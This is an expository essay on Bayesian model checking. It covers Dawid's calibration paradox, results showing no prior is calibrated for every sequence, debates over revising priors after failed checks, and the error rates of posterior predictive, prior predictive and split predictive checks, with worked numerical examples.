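To see why, call the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't) minus the forecast probability the forecast error. Given what the forecaster knew, each error has an expected value of zero, so a bet that pays the error is fair. Suppose a bettor stakes 1 on the first selected day, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on. The variance of the total winnings never exceeds

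¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41

In a series of fair bets with bounded total variance, the total winnings converge to a finite limit with probability one. If the average error stayed at, say, 0.1, the winnings would instead grow without limit, because the bettor would gain roughly 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …).

The forecaster must be almost as confident about a finite record. Hoeffding's bound also applies to the errors on the selected days, even if the events are not independent. For 10,000 selected days, the forecaster must assign a probability below 10⁻²¹ to a gap of 5 percentage points or more between the average forecast and the share of those days on which the event occurred.

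We can apply the same comparison to sequence A, 50 heads followed by 50 tails, using the updated Bayesian model's forecast before each toss.

| Tosses selected | Number | Average forecast of heads | Actual share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 81% | 50% |
| Those after a head | 50 | 94% | 98% |
| Those after a tail | 49 | 69% | 0% |

The freedom to select tosses matters more over a long series. A coin that repeats its last face 70 per cent of the time lands heads on about half of all tosses. The model's forecasts settle near one half, so they look well calibrated overall. But about 70 per cent of the tosses that follow a head are also heads. Dawid suggests selecting these tosses to detect sequences in which each outcome depends on the last, and he considers the whole model discredited if calibration fails.

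### Cromwell's rule and Dawid's paradox

Dennis Lindley advised Bayesians never to give probability zero to anything possible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. Nobody can follow the rule literally when the possible outcomes form a continuous range. A dart, for example, has probability zero of hitting any exact point. Dawid therefore limits the rule to events that we can't ignore in practice.

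Real forecasters are often poorly calibrated, yet by the theorem, every coherent forecaster must give probability zero to being poorly calibrated in the long run. Coherence in de Finetti's sense permits this, since it rules out only bets that are certain to lose. A coherent forecaster may accept a bet that could lose and could never win, if they give the losing outcomes probability zero. Dawid finds it paradoxical that a theory of rationality should require certainty about something that no realistic forecaster would be certain of.

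Expressing the doubt inside the prior doesn't remove the paradox. Suppose a forecaster is about to announce a 30 per cent chance of rain, but gives a 10 per cent probability to the hypothesis that it really rains on 80 per cent of such days. The forecaster's probability of rain is then 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 80, or 35 per cent, so they should announce that instead. The doubt has changed the forecast, but the forecaster must still be certain that the new forecasts are calibrated. Adding a catch-all hypothesis has the same effect. In his conversation with Vovk and Shafer, Dawid said the only answer he could recall from Lindley to the problem of testing Bayesian models was Cromwell's rule. But a forecaster who follows the rule as far as possible still can't doubt their own calibration.

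Dawid proposes that forecasters treat their probabilities like the output of a computer program for medical diagnosis. Doctors use such a program only while it seems to be working, and they modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with what happens to patients. Similarly, Dawid suggests that forecasters should choose in advance an event to which they assign a probability near zero, such as poor calibration over a long period, and become suspicious of their distribution if that event happens. This is Cournot's principle applied to personal beliefs. Dawid calls the process "intrinsically incoherent", but sees no way to avoid it.

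In a comment on Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not the paradox. He argued that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, although they will soon turn out to be wrong. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster has worked out in advance how to respond to every possible observation, including new theories of meteorology, and will never forget anything relevant. Kadane thought this was beyond human ability, but that anyone who managed it could reasonably expect to be calibrated in the infinitely distant future. Such a person would already have decided how to respond to 80 exceedances, so Kadane saw no reason for them to change anything when those occurred.

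Kadane also pointed out that no finite record can prove that calibration will fail in the long run. This makes the paradox less severe, since a forecaster can give 80 exceedances in 100 days a small but positive probability, such as 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But it doesn't help the forecaster with the spring temperatures, who has a finite record and must choose a median for tomorrow. Planning every response in advance doesn't help either if all the plans rest on the same false assumption.

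Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, separates the forecaster's probability distribution from the one that governs the outcomes. Coherence concerns only the forecaster's distribution. To conclude that the average forecast error will in fact go to zero, we must also assume that each forecast is correct under the distribution that governs the outcomes. The theorem therefore gives no assurance to anyone who doesn't already trust the forecaster, and it doesn't show whether forecasters are right to trust themselves.

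### Why no prior is calibrated for every sequence

Dawid considered whether some prior might give calibrated forecasts whatever happened, so that a forecaster who used it could be both coherent and justifiably certain of being calibrated. He thought such a prior unlikely to exist, and *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none does. Oakes lets the chance of rain depend on the forecast, through a rule that never makes the two equal. For example, if the chance of rain is 80 per cent whenever the forecast is 30 per cent, it will rain on about 80 per cent of the days with that forecast. We can construct such a rule for any prior, so every prior is poorly calibrated for some sequences.

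Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, describes a simpler opponent, who makes it snow on exactly the days when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. If we replace snow with heads and use this strategy against the Bayesian model of the coin, the tosses alternate forever, starting with tails. The model gives heads a probability of exactly one half before each tail and slightly less before each head. Half of the tosses are heads, roughly as forecast, but every toss for which the forecast was below one half lands heads.

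The rival model, in which each toss differs from the last with an unknown probability, would soon learn to predict this alternation. But the opponent could defeat the rival model, or any mixture of the two models, with a different sequence.

Belot also argues that such failures are typical in the mathematical sense, which means that one player can always force them in the following game. Two players take turns adding as many tosses as they like to an endless sequence. The first wants the forecaster to be calibrated on both the high and the low forecasts, and the second wants to prevent this. On each turn, the second player copies Belot's opponent until the average error on either the high or the low forecasts reaches a quarter. However the first player responds, the average error reaches a quarter infinitely often, so it never settles at zero.

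The mathematician's sense of "typical" is a weak guide to what we should expect, though. Belot's result implies that a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of one half is poorly calibrated for typical sequences, because the share of heads in them does not settle at one half. Nobody expects this from a fair coin, for which such sequences have probability zero. Dawid had made a similar reply to an earlier result by Mark Schervish, pointing out that the sequences on which every computable forecaster fails have probability zero under any computable prior. But a forecaster can't use this reply to justify their own certainty, because it relies on the kind of probability that is in question. Belot concludes that coherent forecasters must be certain of success even though success is rare among the sequences they consider possible. He thinks this should trouble only people who equate coherence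 with rationality, not practical statisticians.

### Can calibration favour one coherent opinion over another?

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that long-run calibration gives us no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, because every coherent forecaster who receives feedback is certain of achieving it. *The calibration question* (1984) makes the stronger criticism that the long-run criterion is irrelevant to judging the probability of any event. It defines calibration instead in terms of a person's entire body of opinion, and every coherent opinion is well calibrated under this definition.

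Seidenfeld also warned that judging forecasters by short-run calibration encourages them to hide what they know. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 90 per cent chance on five days and a 10 per cent chance on five others, and that these probabilities are right. If we score calibration by the squared gap between the forecast and the observed share of rainy days, these honest forecasts have an expected average score of 0.018. Announcing 50 per cent on all ten days would have a better expected score, 0.009, but would be much less useful.

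Letting a critic select days answers part of this objection. The critic could select the five days on which the forecaster privately expected rain, or look for something observable that distinguishes those days, such as low air pressure. Over a longer series selected in this way, the forecasts of 50 per cent would fail badly. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proves that any two series of forecasts that meet his calibration criterion must eventually agree. If two coherent forecasters disagree permanently, at least one of them must therefore fail the criterion. So although each is certain in advance of passing, the record can favour one over the other. Seidenfeld's argument shows why forecasters can't use their own expectations to establish that they are calibrated, but their forecasts can still be checked against the results.

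Many Bayesians do check their own forecasts. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, argues that all Bayesian work is subjective and needs guidance from both coherence and calibration. The statistician Larry Wasserman called the election forecaster Nate Silver a frequentist because Silver considered calibration perhaps the most important test of a forecast. Gelman responded in a 2012 blog post, *Yes, checking calibration of probability forecasts is part of Bayesian statistics*.

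Calibration alone is too weak a standard, however. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day will be calibrated overall without distinguishing one day from another. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated against every sequence by picking forecasts partly at random. This works even against an opponent like Belot's, if the opponent must act before seeing the random choice.

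### Is it incoherent to revise a prior after a failed check?

Forecasters who find that it rained on only 20 per cent of the days to which they gave a 30 per cent chance of rain may want to recalibrate by announcing 20 per cent on such days in future. According to Dawid, this is incoherent when the forecaster has had feedback, because the forecaster already knew the record when arriving at 30 per cent, and the same information can't justify two different probabilities for the same event.

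Recalibration can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 per cent. Suppose the forecaster changes every 30 per cent to 20 per cent, whatever the event. If one day's forecast is 30 per cent rain, 30 per cent snow and 40 per cent dry, the 40 per cent must become 60 per cent to keep the total at 100. On another day, four possible outcomes have probabilities of 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent, so the 10 per cent must become 40 per cent. A forecast of 40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent would then become 60, 60, 40 and 40 per cent, a total of 200 per cent. The forecaster can avoid this by correcting for specific faults, such as a tendency to overestimate rain, instead of adjusting every forecast of a given probability in the same way.

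Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, admit that the problem extends to all model checking. Analysts need to check their models, they say, "but this destroys the coherence of Bayesian inference". They compare a series of improved models to Cantor's proof that no list can contain every real number. Given any list, Cantor could construct a number missing from it by making the number differ from the nth entry in its nth digit. Similarly, each new model eventually fails in a way that leads to the next, so nobody can write down a single distribution at the start that covers the whole series. Gelman and Yao intend this as a metaphor, but Oakes and Belot come close to making it literal, since they use a prior to construct sequences on which that prior fails.

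One reply is that coherence applies only to bets made at the same time. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the usual betting arguments show how our present probabilities must fit together, including the probability we now give to B supposing that A happens. They don't show that we must adopt this conditional probability once A has happened. On this view, an analyst who holds one coherent set of beliefs on Monday and another on Tuesday is coherent on both days.

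The philosopher David Lewis found a betting argument that does cover changes over time. Suppose an analyst gives a failed check a probability of one in 1,000 and thinks that tails on the next toss would have an even chance after such a failure. The analyst also announces that, if the check does fail, they will raise the probability of tails to 90 per cent. A bookmaker can take advantage of this:

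- Before the check, the analyst sells the bookmaker a ticket that pays 100 pounds if the next toss is tails. The price is 50 pounds, and the sale is cancelled if the check passes.
- The analyst also pays 2 pence for a ticket that pays 20 pounds if the check fails.
- If the check fails, the analyst buys back the first ticket for 90 pounds.

The analyst considers each of these transactions fair but is certain to lose money, about 20 pounds if the check fails and 2 pence if it passes. The usual loss is tiny because a failure is so improbable. If the check could fail only with 80 exceedances in 100 days, the analyst would pay about a millionth of a penny for the second ticket.

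The bookmaker also has to know in advance which way the analyst will change the probability, and so can't be sure of profiting from an analyst who hasn't decided how to revise the model. An analyst who has decided can include the plan in the prior from the start, by giving tails a 90 per cent chance after a failure. So the first reply works for unplanned revisions, which are the ones that model checking is meant to allow. But if coherence doesn't require analysts to change their model only by updating, it doesn't require them to update at all, and Bayesians need another reason to trust the posterior.

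Another reply is that a stated model only approximates what a person believes. Gelman and Yao ask why people who could express their knowledge perfectly in a prior would need Bayesian calculations at all, since they could look at the data and write down the posterior. Like Gelman and Shalizi, they treat the prior as an assumption instead. Kadane's remarks that stating a complete distribution is impossible support the same view, although he made them in defence of coherence.

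Gelman and Yao give an example in which revision makes an analyst more coherent. Suppose an experiment gives an estimate one standard error above zero. With a flat prior, the effect has an 84 per cent probability of being positive, so the analyst should offer odds of 5 to 1. Few people would offer those odds on such a noisy result. An analyst who refuses the bet already has beliefs that conflict with the stated prior, and a prior that favours small effects would remove the conflict.

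The same reasoning applies to sequence A. The statistician I. J. Good recommended imagining possible results before collecting data and asking what one would conclude from them. An analyst who had imagined sequence A would probably have suspected that the tosses were not independent. The model of independent tosses therefore never represented the analyst's beliefs, and adding the rival model after seeing the sequence corrects an omission. By contrast, *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes a change of mind that does not require correcting the model. Someone who knows nothing about a group of students may regard their exam results as exchangeable, then learn that Karl is particularly bright and give him a lower chance of failing. Ordinary updating can produce this change if the person's distribution already connected ability with results.

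This second reply explains most revisions in practice better than the first, but it is easy to abuse, because analysts who have seen the data may convince themselves that they always took the successful rival seriously. If the Bayes factor is 20 in the rival's favour, a prior probability of one in 1,000 gives a posterior of 2 per cent, while a prior of one in ten gives 69 per cent. The choice of prior hardly matters for sequence A, because the Bayes factor is so large. When the evidence is weaker, the analyst needs a written record of the earlier beliefs or a new set of data.

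The second reply does not resolve Dawid's paradox either, since someone who stated all their beliefs perfectly would still have to be certain of their own calibration. But forecasters who know that their stated probabilities are approximations can doubt them without contradicting themselves, just as they can doubt a computer program. Gelman and Yao express this attitude when they call a probability model "a tool for learning, not a suicide pact".

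Neither reply tells the analyst when to revise. Dawid acknowledged that forecasters who revise are not guaranteed to do better than those who remain coherent. If a forecaster's medians are right, changing them whenever at least 60 out of 100 temperatures fall on the same side will spoil good forecasts after about 5.7 per cent of periods of 100 temperatures. Waiting for 80 on the same side reduces this risk to about one in a billion, but if temperatures really exceed the medians 70 per cent of the time, the forecaster will then usually leave the medians unchanged.

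## How reliable are predictive checks as a warning?

Analysts who check models face a trade-off between false alarms, in which a check flags a true model, and missed faults, in which it passes a false one. With posterior predictive checks, the most common kind, analysts often don't know the rate of either error.

### Using the same data twice

Suppose a single measurement y is normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The prior predictive distribution of y then has variance 101 and standard deviation 10.05. If y turns out to be 40, it is 3.98 standard deviations above zero, and the one-sided prior predictive tail probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

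After updating, θ has mean 39.6 and variance 0.99, so a replicated measurement has mean 39.6 and variance 1.99. The observed 40 is only 0.28 standard deviations above that mean, and the posterior predictive tail probability is 0.39. The two values are close because the posterior was already fitted to the measurement. Critics call this double use of the data, because y is used to generate the replications and is then compared with them.

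The posterior predictive tail probability would drop below 0.025 only if y exceeded 279, or 28 prior predictive standard deviations. If the model is true, the tail probability lies between 0.44 and 0.56 about 95 per cent of the time.

Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, give an example in which no data can make the check signal a problem. The model assumes that four measurements come from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown standard deviation, and the check uses the distance of their average from zero. The posterior predictive tail probability never falls below 0.12. If the measurements are 9, 10, 10 and 11, for example, the standard deviation estimated under the model is about 10, which makes an average of 10 only mildly surprising.

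Their remedy is to remove the test statistic's own contribution from the posterior. The model then has to estimate the standard deviation from the scatter of the four measurements around their average. The tail probability drops to about 0.00015, the same as in an ordinary t-test.

### Few false alarms, many missed faults

A tail probability is uniform if, when the model is true, it falls below 0.05 in 5 per cent of cases, below 0.01 in 1 per cent, and so on. Prior predictive tail probabilities have this property when the test statistic is continuous. In 1994, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed that posterior predictive tail probabilities are typically more concentrated around one half. Gelman explains that they fall below a threshold α with probability at most 2α, so a check at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm at most 10 per cent of the time. In nearly all the examples he has seen,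 the rate is below 5 per cent.

The posterior predictive tail probability P is at most α with probability no greater than 2α. If we knew θ, the tail probability U would be uniform, and P is the average of U over the posterior. The quantity max(2α − U, 0) has a mean of 2α². Because this function is convex, replacing U by its average can't increase the mean, so max(2α − P, 0) has a mean of at most 2α². Whenever P is at most α, that quantity is at least α, so the probability of this happening can't exceed 2α²/α, which is 2α.

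The bound applies to data sets drawn from the whole model, including the prior. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, study large samples for each fixed value of the unknown quantities. In one example, a regression model predicts an outcome from one variable, and the check asks whether a second, omitted variable also predicts it. If the two variables have correlation ρ, the false-alarm rate at a nominal 5 per cent is

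1 − Φ(1.645/τ), where τ² = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below x. Their formulas give these rates:

| Correlation ρ | False alarms at a nominal 5% | Power, where a uniform tail probability would give 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 0.25% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.00002% | 0.5% |

When the two variables are closely correlated, the first can reproduce the effect of the second, so fitting the model hides most of the fault before the check begins. The problem disappears when the test statistic's expected value doesn't depend on the model's unknown quantities.

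The number of runs in 100 coin tosses illustrates both situations. Near θ = 1/2, the expected number of runs hardly changes with θ, so the check's false-alarm rate is close to nominal. Suppose instead that a coin lands heads 80 times. Independent tosses would give about 33 runs, with a standard deviation of 3.2 if we hold the number of heads at 80, but 7.5 in posterior replications, where the number of heads varies. A shortage of ten runs is therefore about 3.1 standard deviations when the number of heads is fixed, but only 1.3 in the replications. For such a coin, the large-sample formula gives the posterior predictive check a false-alarm rate of about 6 in 100,000. The check would also detect only 9 per cent of the time a fault that a check with the number of heads fixed would detect 80 per cent of the time.

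Robins and colleagues compare a tail probability whose distribution is unknown to a temperature of 30 degrees with no scale given, which could mean swimming or skiing weather. In their regression example, a posterior predictive tail probability of 0.25 is unremarkable if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 0.99 it corresponds to a uniformly distributed tail probability of about 10⁻¹¹. Few readers of a statistical report could make this conversion, even if the report gave ρ.

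Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, propose calibrating the posterior predictive tail probability by simulating many data sets from the model, carrying out the full posterior predictive check on each, and finding where the original tail probability falls among the results. This generally takes two layers of simulation, which can be slow. In the example with y = 40, the procedure gives the same figure as the prior predictive check, 3 × 10⁻⁵, so it shares that check's sensitivity to the prior.

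Even if a tail probability is uniformly distributed under the model, it doesn't give the odds on that model. When no alternative is stated, Bayarri and Berger suggest using −e p ln(p) as a lower limit on the odds in favour of the model. A tail probability of 0.05 then corresponds to odds of at most about 2.5 to 1 against the model, and 0.001 to at most 53 to 1.

### Conflict between prior and data

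The measurement of 40 may be consistent with a normal distribution of variance 1 around some θ. It conflicts only with the prior, under which θ is probably within 20 of zero. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for prior-data conflict*, distinguish this problem from a failure of the sampling model, in which no value of θ fits the data. Sequence A, 50 heads followed by 50 tails, is an example of such a failure because it doesn't fit independent tosses with any constant θ.

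Evans and Moshonov test for conflict with the prior by comparing only the minimal sufficient statistic with its prior predictive distribution. For coin tosses this statistic is the number of heads, so neither sequence A nor sequence B conflicts with the uniform prior. In Theimer's equipment example, by contrast, 12 failures in 80 trials conflict strongly with a prior with a mean failure rate of one in a hundred.

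The distinction matters because more data can overcome a bad prior but not a bad sampling model. One measurement of 40 gives a posterior mean of 39.6, and a hundred measurements averaging 40 give 39.996. By then the prior barely affects the estimate, but it still conflicts with the data. According to *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026), as data accumulate, this check's tail probability converges to the prior probability of all values of θ whose prior density is no higher than that of the true value. If θ is 40, that limit is about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

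A conflict between the prior and the data can therefore be undeniable but harmless. With a prior standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the same measurement would give a posterior mean of 20, halfway between the prior mean and the measurement, and the conflict would ruin the estimate. A posterior predictive check would detect this conflict too, because the measurement would be 16 standard deviations from the mean of the replications.

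Some analysts now decide in advance how low a tail probability must be to count as a warning. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for choosing and testing priors, uses a default threshold of 0.05. In its clinical trial example, 18 of 40 patients had responded at the interim analysis. The tail probability was 0.50, so the researchers had no reason to reconsider the prior.

### Holding back some of the data

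The simplest way to avoid using the data twice is to fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) recommends this partly because the analyst can reuse the same posterior for many test statistics. Bayarri and Berger instead remove the test statistic's contribution from the posterior, but the paper points out that this leaves only the prior if the statistic contains all the information about θ.

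Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, compare two versions of the split predictive check. A single check fits the model to one part of the data and tests it on the other. A divided check cuts the data into many groups, runs a single check on each, and tests whether the resulting tail probabilities look uniform. Li and Huggins prove that, under certain regularity conditions, both versions have the correct false-alarm rate in large samples.

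In one simulation, they fitted a Poisson model, which forces the variance of a count to equal its mean, to counts whose variance was 201 times too large. They used the average count as the test statistic. They also fitted a geometric model to the delays of 327,346 flights from New York in 2013 and checked a statistic that depends on the average delay. The approximate power at the 5 per cent level was:

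| Check | Simulated counts | Flight delays |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | 0 | 0 |
| Single split | 90% | 50% |
| Divided, large samples | 100% | 100% |

The posterior predictive check missed even the very large error in variance because the Poisson model can match any average. A single split usually detects the error because the averages of the two halves typically differ by about 14 times as much as the model predicts. In about one case in ten, however, the averages are close enough by chance to pass, regardless of how much data there is. The divided check does better because it detects that large differences keep recurring.

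But choosing a better statistic also solved the problem. When Li and Huggins used the average squared count, the posterior predictive check and both split checks all approached 100 per cent power. In another simulation, where individual observations were twice as variable as the model assumed, the posterior predictive check outperformed both split checks.

Small samples bring out other differences. Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, from 1882, include a few values far too low for a normal distribution. Li and Huggins obtained these two-sided tail probabilities:

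| Test statistic | Posterior predictive | Single split | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.592 |
| 95th percentile | 0.010 | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.944 | below 0.001 | 0.239 |

The divided check missed the fault because each of its groups contained so few measurements. The other two detected it, but partly through different statistics.

Split checks can also raise false alarms when the prior is influential. Li and Huggins tested a Poisson model whose true rate was at the 95th percentile of the prior, so the sampling model was right but the prior was somewhat off. They advise against a single split check if the prior supplies 10% or more of the combined information in the prior and the fitting data. For the divided check, the limit is 1%, because it tests many tail probabilities together and can pick up a slight distortion that they all share.

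The analyst must also decide how to split the data. Fitting the coin model to the first 50 tosses of sequence A and predicting the number of heads in the last 50 exposes a severe failure. If we fit it to the odd-numbered tosses and test it on the even-numbered ones, each set contains 25 heads and 25 tails, and the check passes. Li and Huggins found the same problem with a regression model of flight delays. The tail probability was 0.626 when they held out observations from throughout the year, but below 0.001 when they held out the final part of the year. The second result is a concern for anyone who wants to forecast future delays.

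Covington and Miller (2025) avoid splitting the data. They use the fact that, if the model is true, a single draw of θ from the posterior has the prior distribution when we average over possible data sets. They convert such draws and the data into quantities that should be uniform under the model, then apply ordinary tests of uniformity. In the example with y = 40, a typical draw is θ = 39.6, which has a prior tail probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The difference between y and θ is unremarkable, so the check locates the fault in the prior.

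*Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) shows that a check on new data keeps its nominal error rate only if the error in the predicted average of the statistic is small compared with the standard error of that average in the new data. If the prediction is one standard error too low, a one-sided check at the 5 per cent level will flag the model 26 per cent of the time. With four times as much new data, the same error equals two standard errors, and the rate rises to 64 per cent.

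### What Greenland and Gelman want from a check

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland considers uniform tail probabilities essential, and Gelman does not. They argued about an example in Gelman's *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (2013). It resembles the one above but has a prior standard deviation of 100 and a measurement of 500. The prior predictive tail probability is 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the posterior predictive tail probability is 0.486.

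Gelman prefers the second figure. The posterior for θ is centred on 499.95 with a standard deviation of 1, which is what one would infer from the measurement alone. Changing the prior standard deviation from 50 to 5,000 barely affects this posterior, but it changes the prior predictive tail probability from about 10⁻²³ to 0.46. He sees no point in a warning that depends heavily on an assumption with little effect on the conclusion.

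In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Greenland replied that a measurement of 500 shows that "something is terribly wrong" with the prior expectations or the data. Someone may have misrecorded a value by an order of magnitude or committed fraud. He would report the contradiction rather than combine the prior with the data, even if the prior had little effect on the result.

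Gelman and Greenland also disagreed about the phrase "double use". Gelman argued that a posterior predictive tail probability conditions on the data once, like any other posterior probability. A value of 0.4 means that, if we believe the model, a replication has a 40 per cent chance of exceeding the observed result. Greenland answered that the data appear twice in the formula, and that a check can be a valid posterior probability without having good error rates.

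Gelman and Greenland are both right about the mathematics, and their remaining disagreement is about what a check is for. Gelman wants to know whether the fitted model predicts well enough for its intended use, and he doesn't treat a passed check as evidence that the model is true. Greenland wants a warning about any identifiable mistake in the data, the sampling model or the prior. If 500 is a genuine measurement, the posterior will predict further measurements of the same quantity well. But if someone typed 500 instead of 50, the next measurement will be near 50, and the posterior predictive check will not have warned of the error.

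The intended use can also change within a single analysis. Gelman gives the example of a model with a very vague prior for differences between groups and plenty of data on each group. The model may predict new observations from the same groups well but predict poorly for a new group, because those predictions depend only on the vague prior.

Gelman accepts that the check he prefers, the posterior predictive check, sometimes misses problems it is meant to detect. Suppose an analyst wants to test the skewness of 1,000 values but has observed only ten, and simulates the other 990 from the model. The check then mostly compares the model with itself and will almost never signal a problem, even if the ten real values are badly skewed. In this case, he thinks a recalibrated tail probability would be much better.

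Greenland suggested always reporting a prior predictive or recalibrated check next to the posterior predictive one. This seems the best policy when the extra computation is feasible. In the disputed example, a reader could see from the two figures that the prior and the measurement contradict each other, and that the contradiction hardly affects the estimate if the measurement is sound.

### Large samples and small faults

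Gelman's view that he could reject any of his models with enough data gives him another reason not to maximise power. Suppose a coin repeats its last face 50.5 per cent of the time, but is otherwise fair. We check the model of independent, fair tosses by counting repeats:

| Tosses | Typical excess of repeats, in standard deviations | One-sided tail probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
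| 10,000 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The fault is the same in every row. Someone who bet one pound at even odds on a repeat before each toss would gain one penny per toss on average.

Another coin repeats its last face 70 per cent of the time, and the same bet would earn 40 pence per toss. After 100 tosses, the typical tail probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. This second fault is 40 times as large as the first, but its tail probability is far less extreme because we have fewer tosses. Ranking faults by tail probability would therefore put the trivial one first. The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox also arises from judging large samples by a fixed tail probability, but here the simpler model is false, and we are asking whether the error matters.

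Li and Huggins recognise that low power against tiny faults can be an advantage, since small departures from a model are "almost inevitable". The divided check loses this advantage because, with enough data, it will detect almost any departure that affects its tail probabilities. It is therefore suitable for testing a physical law that should hold exactly, but less suitable for testing a regression model of voters or flight delays.

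Estimating the size of the fault is more useful for deciding what to do than calculating the tail probability. A 95 per cent interval for the chance of repeating would be about 50.4 to 50.6 per cent for the first coin after a million tosses, and about 61 to 79 per cent for the second after 100 tosses. An analyst who considers deviations of up to one percentage point harmless can keep using the independence model for the first coin but should replace it for the second.

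A follower of Cournot's principle can include this tolerance in the prespecified event. For example, they could specify, before a million tosses, the event that the share of repeats differs from one half by more than one percentage point. If the tosses are independent and the coin is fair, this event has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁹. The coin that repeats 50.5 per cent of the time would almost certainly stay within the tolerance, while one that repeats 52 per cent of the time would almost certainly exceed it.
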